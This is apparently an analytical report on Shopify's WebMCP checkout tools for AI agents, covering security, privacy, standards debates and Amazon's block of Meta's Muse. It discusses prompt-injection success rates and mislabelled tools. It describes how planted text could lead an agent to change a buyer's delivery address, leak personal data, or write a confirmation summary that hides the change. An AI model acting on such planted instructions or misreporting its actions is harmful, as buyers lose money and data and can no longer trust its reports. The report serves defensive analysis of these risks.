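In August 2025, Anthropic published results from 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, for its Claude extension for Chrome. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In November 2025, the company reported an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with further protections. The later test used a different attacker, so the improvement can't be measured exactly by comparing the two sets of results.

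WASP, a benchmark that Meta researchers published in 2025, measures both how often agents start to follow planted instructions and how often they achieve the attacker's goal. The agents started to follow the instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but achieved the goal in at most 17%. Some failed because they weren't capable enough to finish the task. Agents have become much more capable since then, so developers can't rely on such failures to protect buyers.

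None of these tests used Shopify's checkout tools, and newer agents may do better. But even a low success rate matters when many agents read the same text. If 10,000 agents read an instruction planted in a popular product's details and 1% followed it, it would mislead 100 of them. Google wrote in its June 2026 guidance that attacks on the web were becoming more common and that no model could guarantee safety by itself, though it gave no success rate.

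### Tools that don't match their descriptions

WebMCP doesn't check that a tool's description is true. The proposal's security document states that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." Jones (2025) quoted this sentence to W3C's security group and argued for a separate layer to test a tool's intent against its results. He feared that without one, an agent could start ordering goods with his credit card.

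A dishonest site could deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by adding `readOnlyHint` to one that changes an order, so that an agent calls it without asking the buyer. MCP has had similar labels since March 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reports five proposals for new ones. More labels would help agents on honest sites, but a dishonest site can set any of them falsely. The documentation for agent-browser, software that lets AI agents control a browser, therefore says that a page's hints can't override the agent's own rules for confirming actions.

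A description can also be honest but unclear. Huang's example is a shopping tool called `finalizeCart`, which could show the buyer the final cart or buy everything in it. Shopify's `complete_checkout` is similarly ambiguous, since an AI model could read the name as an instruction to fill in the remaining fields. But the tool's description makes clear that it places the order, and UCP uses the same name for the same operation at every store, so agent developers can prepare for it.

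The third cause is drift, in which a site's developers change the page but forget to update the tool. Suppose a wine shop adds an age check to its "Add to cart" button. If the shop's tool uses separate code, an agent can still add wine without the check. Nobody looking at the page would notice, because the button works correctly.

Shopify reduces this risk by using the same code for people and agents. Both go through the checkout's validation, so a merchant who changes a delivery rule doesn't also have to change the tools. On a site with separate code for its tools, developers have to make the change twice.

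But the tools can still fail to apply a rule that exists only in the page's design. A merchant might limit buyers to two mugs only by disabling a button in the store's theme. `update_cart` doesn't press that button, so it might accept three. Validation also can't check whether an order is what the buyer wanted. If Maya's agent orders the wrong mugs to a valid address, the order can still pass validation.

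Code from other companies can also cause mismatches on the storefront. A script that a merchant's app adds to the page can register its own tools, which have the same origin as Shopify's. WebMCP doesn't allow two tools with the same name on one page, so the app can't add a second `update_cart` once Shopify has registered its own. But it could still register a tool with a similar name and a misleading description. An agent that knows the names of Shopify's tools can ignore the others, or ask the buyer before using them.

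Site developers can catch some mistakes by testing. In Google's *Evals for WebMCP*, a user asks for a small pizza, and the test checks that the model calls `set_pizza_size` with the value "Small". Passing shows that the model understood the tool's description, but the test would still pass if the tool then ordered a large pizza, so developers also have to check what happens on the page. An agent can similarly check its changes by reading the checkout after each one, although a dishonest site could return false data there too.

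### The buyer's session and personal data

Shopify's browser tools take no authentication token, so an attacker can't steal one from the agent's conversation history. But the tools act with the authority of the buyer's session, so the agent doesn't need a token to use them.

A token can limit what an agent may do, for example by letting it read a checkout but not pay. Shopify describes no such limit for a browser session. If a shopper is logged in to Shop Pay and the checkout is ready, their agent can call `complete_checkout` as well as `get_checkout`. Any restriction has to come from the agent's own software or the browser.

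`get_checkout` can return the buyer's email address, phone number and delivery address, along with the items being bought. An agent might call the tool without asking the buyer, because it only reads the checkout. A misled agent could then copy the buyer's address to another website. The order itself might be more sensitive than the address, for example if it includes medicine.

Some of this data leaves the buyer's computer even when nothing goes wrong. If the agent's AI model runs on a company's servers, the agent sends the checkout there for the model to read. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that users lose control of their data at this point. The developer can reduce the exposure by removing details the model doesn't need, such as Maya's phone number when the task is to compare delivery prices.

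Sites can also ask for more personal information than a tool needs. Huang compares a tool that searches for dresses by size and price with one that also asks for the shopper's age, location and whether she is pregnant. An agent that knows the answers might fill them all in, and the site could build a profile of someone who never gave their name. UCP's fixed fields make an unusual request at checkout easier to spot. Google advises that agents share personal information only when a tool strictly needs it, and a critic can also check whether they follow this advice.

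The agent may also carry data between sites that the browser keeps apart. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one site can't read a page from another. But an agent that can read every open tab could take an address from Maya's checkout and type it into a different site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found wide differences in how the agents could interact with web content. The buyer's protection therefore depends partly on which browser they use.

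Google recommends limiting an agent to the sites it needs for the task, which for a purchase might be the store and the buyer's bank. This is harder when the buyer wants to compare mugs across many sites, any of which could contain text planted to manipulate the agent. A developer could have one agent read those sites and pass only the chosen product to a second agent, which has access to the checkout.

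Google warns developers to share their site's tools only with other sites they would trust with the same data. This precaution doesn't protect the buyer from a malicious browser extension. According to Search Engine Journal's report on Google's guidance, an extension with permission to access a page can already run its own code there without WebMCP.

The most serious outcome at checkout would be an order charged to the buyer's saved card but shipped to someone else's address. When the buyer is logged in, the tools allow every step of this. The damage is limited because the agent can't leak the card number or add items from the checkout page, and the bank or the merchant may stop a suspicious payment.

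A buyer who notices the wrong address can also refuse the order, but only if the confirmation is accurate. If the same misled model writes the summary that Maya sees, it could show her the old address. The agent's software should instead display the address and total from the checkout object without passing them through the model.

### Whether WebMCP adds to the danger

WebMCP's developers and reviewers disagree about how much of this the standard should have to solve. The minutes of their discussions are in *Incubation* (2026), from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed additions to the web.

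At a meeting in August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google argued that the problems come from AI agents in general. An agent can type a social security number into a pizza site's ordinary form, and no function on a web page can stop an agent from reading its user's email and putting personal details on the wrong site. He wanted browsers and agents to provide the protections, because if they were part of WebMCP and the proposal failed, agents would still use the web without them.

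Matthew Atkinson, a TAG reviewer, accepted that agents already carry these risks. But he argued that adding WebMCP would bring agents into the web platform itself, and that a new feature should improve on the current situation. In July he had warned that approving it would standardize security and privacy holes with no known solution. Sarah Drasner replied in August that WebMCP is already an improvement, because agents otherwise scrape the page. She wanted the group to compare what happens with and without it.

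On a Shopify checkout, an agent that reads only the checkout object sees less third-party text than one that reads the whole page. But a misled agent can change an address with one call and place the order with another. The tools may also increase total harm if they lead many more people to let agents pay, even if each purchase becomes safer.

### Web Bot Auth

The defences so far protect the buyer, but Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signing an agent's requests, mainly helps the website. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are writing the standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

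It uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the store uses the public key to check the signature. A simplified request could look like this:

```http
GET /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: mugs.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
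Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
  keyid="example-key";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:c2lnbmF0dXJl:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the store the location of the public key. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature` contains the signature. `@authority` stands for the store's web address, so a copy of this signature won't work at a different store. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and this signature expires after one minute.

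A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's private key signed the request, not that the buyer consented or that the agent is behaving properly. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection still signs its requests as usual.

The signature may not cover the order either. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), an earlier IETF draft, requires an agent to sign the site's address or the full web address of the request, together with the times and key details. It doesn't require the agent to sign the data it sends, such as the delivery address. A call to `complete_checkout` has no signature of its own because it runs a function inside the page. The agent signs the requests that its browser then sends to Shopify.

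If Maya and her agent share a browser, the store may not be able to tell which of them acted. If the browser signed every request, it would also sign those from Maya's own clicks. To sign only the agent's requests, it would have to track which changes on the page the agent made.

Shopify encourages bots and agents to sign their requests through its rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. In *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026), Shopify announced stricter limits for bots and agents from 30 May 2026, with the strictest for those that don't sign. The limits cover store pages that Shopify hosts and the Storefront API, which software uses to read a store's products. Operators can use Web Bot Auth without registering with Cloudflare.

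Merchants who want to scan their own stores can get ready-made signatures from Shopify. According to http.dev's *Signature-Agent*, requests signed this way give Shopify's address as the signer, so the signature shows that Shopify vouches for the visitor but doesn't identify the merchant.

Web Bot Auth works best for companies that want stores to recognize them. A dishonest operator can leave out the signature and make its agent look like an ordinary person using Chrome, since people don't sign their requests. Shopify then has to detect the agent from its behavior, such as how fast it sends requests. An agent that buys one pair of mugs at a normal pace may be very hard to distinguish from a person.

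## Who supports the tools and who resists them

Shopify could add tools to its stores on its own, but buyers can use them only if their browser supports WebMCP and their agent can call tools. Google and Microsoft back the proposal, while Apple's Safari engineers oppose it. Retailers disagree too, and Amazon has blocked a shopping agent that Shopify chose to work with.

### WebMCP's status and its backers

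WebMCP is still a draft. The Web Machine Learning Community Group, which publishes it, says it is neither a W3C standard nor on W3C's standards track. A community group can develop an idea, but a W3C working group has to take it up before it can become a standard. In September 2026, W3C was trying to form a working group on communication between web pages and browsers with agents, according to W3C TAG's minutes.

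The WebMCP draft has one editor from Microsoft and two from Google. Both companies have an agent in their own browser, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, so they would benefit directly if more websites offered tools. Google's early preview in Chrome had attracted much of the attention, but Brosset (2026), a member of the Edge team, reminded developers in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* that the proposal did not come from Google alone.

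InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) reported Chrome's origin trial in June. The trial let Shopify offer its storefront tools in several Chromium browsers. WebMCP had apparently not become a regular Chrome feature by 26 October, when the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) listed concerns to address before WebMCP ships.

Support in Chromium alone leaves out many buyers. McSaveney cites StatCounter's figures for New Zealand in September: Chrome had 57% of browsing, Safari 24%, Edge 9% and Firefox 4%.

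### Safari's opposition

On 11 June, the team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine, formally opposed WebMCP. WebKit's Mike Wyrzykowski, quoted in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026), argues that if an agent finds a page hard to use, the page's own code is missing information. He says developers should add that information in the HTML or with ARIA, a set of attributes that describe controls to screen readers.

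Suppose a store forgets to label the express delivery option at checkout. A blind buyer's screen reader announces a radio button but not what it does, and an agent that reads the accessibility tree has the same problem. A label would help both. If the store instead gives agents a tool for choosing delivery, the agent can finish the purchase but the blind buyer still can't.

WebKit also considers an agent a kind of assistive technology, like a screen reader. In its view, an agent should use a site as its user would, and the site shouldn't treat it differently. A WebMCP tool call reveals that an agent is involved, so a site could use the call to single out people who shop with agents.

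The third objection is about reliability. WebKit, quoted in Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, points out that an agent still chooses a tool by reading a description in ordinary language. The description may be ambiguous, and the browser can't verify it. In benchmarks by Shopify and nekuda, tools were more reliable than operating the page directly on most tasks. This answers part of the objection, though the developers in those tests were trying to write honest, useful tools.

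### The supporters' replies

A WebMCP author at Google asked WebKit whether it would accept a version with only the form interface, which would tie every tool to a form that people can also use. The author also asked what changes would make the JavaScript interface acceptable. WebKit had not answered either question by mid-June, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (Osman, 2026).

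In August, Google's Farolino (2026) argued that better HTML would not be enough. He pointed out that Apple's Siri controls Mac apps through App Intents, which lets developers define actions that other software can call. Mac apps already describe their controls well for screen readers, yet Apple chose a separate layer of actions. This is a strong reply to the claim that good labels make tools unnecessary, though Apple could answer that apps and the open web need different rules.

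Weiss similarly argued from Shopify's experience that HTML could perhaps gain a standard way to mark an "Add to cart" button, but that Shopify's tools also search policies, show product variants and open order histories, and other kinds of sites need entirely different tools. Idan Levin of nekuda added that if HTML described every action with its inputs, outputs and effects, it would amount to a set of tools anyway.

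Weiss responded to the risk of discrimination by saying that sites can already use bot detection to turn agents away. He worries more that a site will block a welcome agent as a bot because it has no way to recognize it.

Osman, writing about accessibility, accepts parts of both arguments. Labels can identify a page's date picker and passenger counter for an agent, but they can't express a whole task such as booking a family's flights. Some disabled people could benefit greatly from agents that handle whole tasks. Osman cites Léonie Watson, a screen reader user who chairs W3C's board. She has described an assistant that lets her search for clothes and fill a basket by voice, which is almost the only way she has been able to shop for clothes independently.

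Osman worries about the effect on the ordinary page. Google describes tools as thin wrappers around things a site can already do, but the draft's `addToCart` example contacts the store's server directly, without using the page. If the page's button doesn't work with a keyboard, the tool still succeeds, and the store has less reason to notice the fault. Osman would require each tool to connect to a real control that people can use.

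Shopify's cart tools partly achieve this because they share code with the store's apps, but a faulty button in the theme could still go unnoticed.

### Mozilla and the W3C review

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was cautious about WebMCP. In June, a Mozilla reviewer proposed a neutral position until there was evidence of how sites used it. By August, according to Google's Farolino, Mozilla had agreed that agents need something beyond HTML and supported the JavaScript interface in particular, although it wanted changes. On 9 October, Farolino wrote that Google was making changes to win Mozilla's support, and Mozilla was preparing an updated position. The TAG was still waiting for that position on 26 October.

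A compromise is difficult because WebKit objects mainly to the JavaScript interface, which is the part Mozilla prefers, according to Farolino. Shopify's checkout tools would also be hard to build without that interface.

The TAG has no agreed position either. One reviewer, Christian Liebel, likes the proposal. Another, Marcos Caceres, contributed to WebKit's opposition and thinks other solutions may work better. He also fears that developers will write descriptions to suit particular AI models. In its October update, the TAG accepted that tools could make agents faster and less error-prone, but it raised several concerns:

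- Some functions might become available to agents but not to people.
- Developers might have less reason to make their pages accessible.
- An AI model has to understand the language of a tool's description, which could be a problem for small models.
- The name suggests a closer relationship to MCP than WebMCP has.

At a July meeting of accessibility specialists, one participant asked whether everyone would be able to use the capabilities that sites expose to agents (W3C, 2026). People who keep agents turned off for privacy or security reasons might not know that these capabilities exist.

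The TAG plans to publish separate advice on agent browsing in general. Its members have discussed a verdict like "proceed with caution", which wouldn't stop Google or Microsoft from continuing.

### Which agents can call the tools

An agent doesn't need a contract with Shopify to find the checkout tools, because the page registers them through a shared interface. It does need software that supports WebMCP. The evidence for this is clearer for some agents than for others:

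| Agent | WebMCP support | Who can use the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Yes, in its built-in browser | People who use the desktop app |
| Cloudflare's Kitesurf | Yes | Developers using Cloudflare's browser service |
| Gemini in Chrome | Google is adding support | For auto browse, paying subscribers in the US and India as of mid-October |
| Meta's Muse | Not confirmed | People in the US and Canada |

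Southern's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (2026) named OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare in late August as companies putting WebMCP into live products. OpenAI also ran a contest, the WebMCP Challenge, and Cloudflare offers WebMCP support to its customers and in Kitesurf.

Google has a role in the proposal, but its position is not entirely clear. Farolino wrote that Google and Microsoft had found that tools worked far better for Gemini and Copilot than operating the page. In September, PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) described both companies as enabling support in their browsers. Neither statement shows that a buyer can already ask Gemini or Copilot to place a Shopify order with `complete_checkout`.

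Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September. It can shop, check email, manage calendars and book reservations. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, Muse runs on a computer in the cloud with its own browser, asks before it spends money, and pays with a card generated for each transaction.

Shopify has a partnership with Meta that lets Muse pay with Shop Pay, but this doesn't show that Muse uses the WebMCP tools, since it could place the orders through a server instead. PPC Land reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three ways to check out. A generated card wouldn't work with Shopify's browser tools, because an agent can't enter a new card number through them. To use the tools, Muse would need a card saved in Shop Pay or another way to finish the purchase.

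### How much people use them

Shopify does not appear to have published how many orders agents have placed with its checkout tools. The largest available figure, from Chrome's trial, is for tool registrations rather than purchases. In August, Farolino reported that websites had registered tools about 172 million times through the JavaScript interface and about 20,000 times through HTML forms. He took this as a sign that developers strongly prefer JavaScript.

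Shopify alone could account for much of the total of 172 million tool registrations. Its storefront pages each carried ten tools by mid-July, so about 17 million page views in browsers taking part in the trial would produce that many, even if no visitor had an agent. The total may therefore reflect one company's choice of interface, repeated across its stores, more than the preferences of many developers.

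Other figures measure interest in shopping with AI generally, rather than in these tools. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by October. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says shopping is its most common use. In a November survey by the National Retail Federation, about half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI in some way to help with purchases. That could include asking a chatbot for gift ideas and then buying the gift without it.

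Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few of its customers were buying through outside shopping agents, and described the experience as "still not great". Amazon had been blocking the most prominent of these agents for over a month by then, so its sales are a poor measure of how many people would use one if they could.

### What merchants can control

Shopify turned the tools on by default and has documented an off switch only for the storefront tools on Hydrogen, where developers can set `webMcp` to `false` from version 2026-10. The checkout tools stay on, so a merchant who uses the setting may still receive orders from agents. For example, a buyer could fill the cart by hand and then ask an agent to complete the purchase.

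Shopify might prefer not to let merchants turn the tools off in Liquid stores or checkouts, because agents are more useful if they can expect tools at every store. But agents already have to handle some checkouts without tools, so an off switch wouldn't create a new technical problem.

PayPal plans to give merchants more choice. It is building WebMCP support for online stores that use its payment services, and says the feature is for merchants that want to let agents check out on their site. PayPal will keep payment approval and authentication within its own system. Merchants have less to worry about if they can decide when to start accepting agents, but those that never turn the feature on will miss any sales it brings.

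### What merchants gain

The main benefit is completing a purchase that a buyer might otherwise abandon. If an agent can fill in an address and choose delivery quickly, the buyer has less time to lose patience. Shopify's benchmark supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't measure whether merchants sell more.

Agents can also help buyers search by criteria that a store's filters don't cover. Weiss gives the example of lightweight skis 175 to 177 cm long and 80 to 85 mm wide underfoot. Without an agent, a buyer may have to open each product page to check the measurements. An agent could search the catalogue, read the product details and show only the skis that match, if the merchant has published the measurements.

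Weiss compares an agent helping with a larger purchase to an experienced salesperson. Someone planning a home improvement project could describe it to their agent, which would work out what materials are needed and find them in the store. The merchant could build its own assistant, but WebMCP lets it rely on the one the buyer already uses.

Shopify sees an advantage in keeping buyers on the merchant's own site, which is greatest when the buyer watches the page. If the agent works in the background, the buyer may see little more of the store than they would with a server-side purchase.

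### Offers that an agent skips

Many stores interrupt buyers on purpose with newsletter pop-ups, discount wheels and suggestions for extra products. McSaveney warns that an agent may ignore these or get stuck on them.

Suppose the store where Maya Lopez is buying mugs lets new visitors spin a wheel for up to 15% off in exchange for an email address. Her agent adds the mugs with `update_cart` and never spins the wheel, so Maya misses a possible discount. The store misses a newsletter subscriber, but it keeps the money it would have given away.

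Suggestions in the cart work differently, because an agent's changes can also open the theme's side panel. The panel might offer a matching teapot, which Maya can see if she is watching but not if she has asked the agent to work in another tab.

Merchants can reduce the effect by putting offers where agents will read them. A discount that the checkout applies automatically should appear in the checkout object, so an agent can tell the buyer about it. Agents probably won't find a discount hidden behind a spin-to-win wheel. Selling extra products may be harder, because a buyer who asks for two mugs may have told the agent to buy nothing else.

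A merchant may have a legal reason for an age check, so a wine shop can't let agents skip it as if it were an optional advertisement.

### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta refused. Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, less than two weeks after its launch. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the store's Conditions of Use.

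*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would access the store, and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. It accused Muse of scraping account data and said it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages and show people products that don't reflect their purchase history.

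An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app typically lists a restaurant and sells its food to the public, while Muse uses a store at the request of someone who could shop there anyway. But both put another company between a business and its customer.

Meta didn't respond to press questions about the block. It had addressed one of the complaints at Muse's launch, when it said that people's passwords and payment methods go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them. This is consistent with Amazon's claim that Muse stores customers' login details, so the two companies may disagree only about whether such storage is acceptable.

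On 21 September, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced the partnership with Muse for Shop Pay payments on all Shopify stores. Shopify and Amazon have different reasons to welcome or fear shopping agents. Shopify doesn't sell the goods, and an agent's purchase with Shop Pay still uses Shopify's wallet. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, and an agent could skip the advertisements on its pages.

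### The legal limits of a block

Amazon's choice of argument reflects a recent defeat in court. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon. A district court temporarily barred the agent from the store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. The appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian laws against unauthorized computer access (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

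According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court reasoned that when someone asks Comet's assistant to do a task on Amazon, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The same reasoning could help Meta, but a court might treat Muse differently because it runs in the cloud, whereas Comet is a browser.

The ruling concerned a temporary order and doesn't require stores to admit agents. The court sent the case back for further proceedings. Amazon has since relied on its contract with customers, the Conditions of Use. On 21 September, it also filed a new complaint against Perplexity, which it accuses of misleading the appeals court.

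A `robots.txt` rule would not have helped Amazon much in blocking Meta's Muse. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that such a rule has to name the visitor it applies to, and Muse gave Amazon no name to use. The block worked, so Amazon evidently recognized Muse another way.

### Talks between Amazon and Meta

By late November, Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to the block. Herrera, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the main issues are advertising and search results. Amazon is worried about losing advertising revenue and about the quality of the products Muse would recommend, and its executives fear that shopping agents will weaken its relationship with customers. Any agreement would probably need both chief executives' approval, and it was unclear whether the companies would reach one.

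The companies also have to decide how Muse would connect to the store. If Amazon offered its own tools, it could choose which products a search returned and include sponsored ones. But Muse would still select which of those products to show the buyer, so tools alone wouldn't settle the argument over advertising.

Jassy said in November that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". This suggests Amazon objects more to Muse's terms of access than to shopping by agents in general. Amazon also has its own AI shopping plans, which an agreement with Meta could support or undermine.

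### Walmart's accidental blocks

A store can also block agents it wants to let in. Walmart is a Muse partner, but McSaveney, citing a TechCrunch report of 6 October, writes that Walmart's site was stopping agents with a button meant to verify that visitors are human. A Walmart spokesperson said the blocks were unintentional.

Parvez (2026) writes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that a common reason for blocking agents is mistaking them for scrapers, programs that copy data from large numbers of pages. Shopping agents and scrapers can both move through a site faster than a person and skip the mouse movements that a security system expects.

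WebMCP can't get an agent past a store's bot detection by itself. If a verification page appears before the store loads, the agent never reaches the page that registers the tools. A buyer who is watching the browser can press the verification button, but an agent working in the cloud may have to stop and ask for help. A retailer that wants orders from agents therefore has to change its bot detection as well, for example by recognizing signed requests.
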